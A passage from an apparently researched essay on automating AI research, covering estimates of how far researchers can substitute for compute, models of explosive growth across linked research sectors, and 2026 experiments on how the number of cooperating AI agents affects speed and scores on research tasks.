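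Extra researchers could also make up for scarce experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well researchers can replace compute. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can increase research effort without limit on a fixed stock of chips, but if σ is below 1, there is a ceiling. For example, if σ is 0.5 and researchers and compute have equal weight, effort is the harmonic mean of the two, so a lab that starts with one unit of each can at most double its effort by adding researchers.

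Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured research compute directly, they got 2.58, which implies that researchers are a good substitute for compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The data are therefore compatible with almost any view of how much chips limit progress. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

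More skilful researchers also get more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, applies its results to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better judgement alone can make research keep accelerating. This happened in 51% of simulations with one forecaster's settings and in 88% with the rate of improvement that *TasteVal* measured. *TasteVal* calls the figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

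Research outside AI could also shorten the links. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that make one another more productive, and an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time.

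A second sector can change the outcome. Suppose each doubling of software quality leads to enough extra research for another 0.8 doublings. One initial doubling then produces five in total, and progress stops. Now suppose each software doubling also leads to 0.3 doublings in chips, and each chip doubling leads to another 0.9 software doublings. Every software doubling then leads to 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.07 more, so progress continues indefinitely, although neither sector could sustain it alone.

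Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Trammell criticizes models like theirs for letting research speed up without limit as inputs grow. But the two arguments overlap, because faster chips shorten every experiment and so also raise Trammell's ceiling on research speed. They differ on how quickly that ceiling rises compared with the number of researchers.

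### Experiments on the size of agent teams

Nobody appears to have run Trammell's proposed NanoGPT experiment, but several teams have varied the number of agents on other fixed problems.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, gave one, two, four or eight agents up to 72 hours on each of 30 past machine learning competitions. Every agent had its own graphics chip. A central program kept all the solutions, selected good ones and handed them to agents to modify or combine. The scores below are average percentile ranks against the human contestants, with standard errors of three to four points.

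| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without shared solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents achieved in 3 hours what one agent achieved in 24, a speedup of about eight times. This corresponds to a λ of 1.5, which the standard models rule out. Going from four agents to eight made no measurable difference after 24 or 72 hours. Eight agents that didn't share solutions did well early but ended up about level with a single agent.

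*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which used up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and formalizing a mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result. On one machine learning task, a single agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12, while a pair of agents sharing notes scored about five points higher in 6 hours. This too is a more than proportional speedup.

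Larger numbers of agents helped much less. Twenty agents working separately got 60–94% of the improvement that about 100 got, depending on the task. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts should be 1.54 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100 only 2.51, so 90 more attempts add less than one standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues put all the agents in one team on four tasks. Scores fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8–30%. Agents copied promising solutions quickly, which helped small teams but seems to have drawn large ones towards a single approach. The large teams had only one to five runs per size, and some of the decline may come from the design of their shared forum, which listed only the newest and unread posts.

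One reason for the large early gains is that single agents get stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's changes shrank from about 100 lines of code to a few as its record of past attempts grew. They compared one agent with four that split the same budget. The four scored 21% higher on a programming contest, but the average scores were identical on training a small language model, the task closest to Trammell's. Four agents can spend a budget in about a quarter of the time, so an equal score could still mean a large speedup. But the single agent may have reached its final score long before its money ran out, which would make the speedup smaller.

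Tan's team then had four communicating agents periodically discard everything except their best solution and start again. This gave the best results on all four tasks, averaging 10% better than separate agents on the same budget. A single agent given only the best solution also improved faster than one that kept its history. Part of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from offsetting a weakness that future agents won't have.

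In these experiments, λ was above 1 for the first few agents and close to zero or negative for the last few dozen. These results fit a ceiling better than a constant exponent, but they don't show where the ceiling would be for a whole field, because each task had one automatic score and some had a maximum that the best teams reached. A field has many open problems, and a company could assign separate teams to them.

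The rate of experiments can also hit a limit. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents with specialist roles completed 18.15 training trials an hour, about eight times one agent's rate. Ten identical agents reached about 7.4 times that rate. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with more than a thousand agent sessions, in which agents queued for graphics chips that were busy only 13% of the time. This happened because each agent reserved a chip even while preparing its code on an ordinary processor. After the operators fixed this and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same chips.

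Better organization can therefore raise the ceiling, but putting one agent in charge can make a team do worse. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialist roles produced code that ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than the code of agents working independently. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), agents that criticized one another's proposals before running them reached a target loss for a small language model in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. But when Wang's team had one agent assign all the work, the others had to wait for instructions and couldn't read one another's findings. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5.
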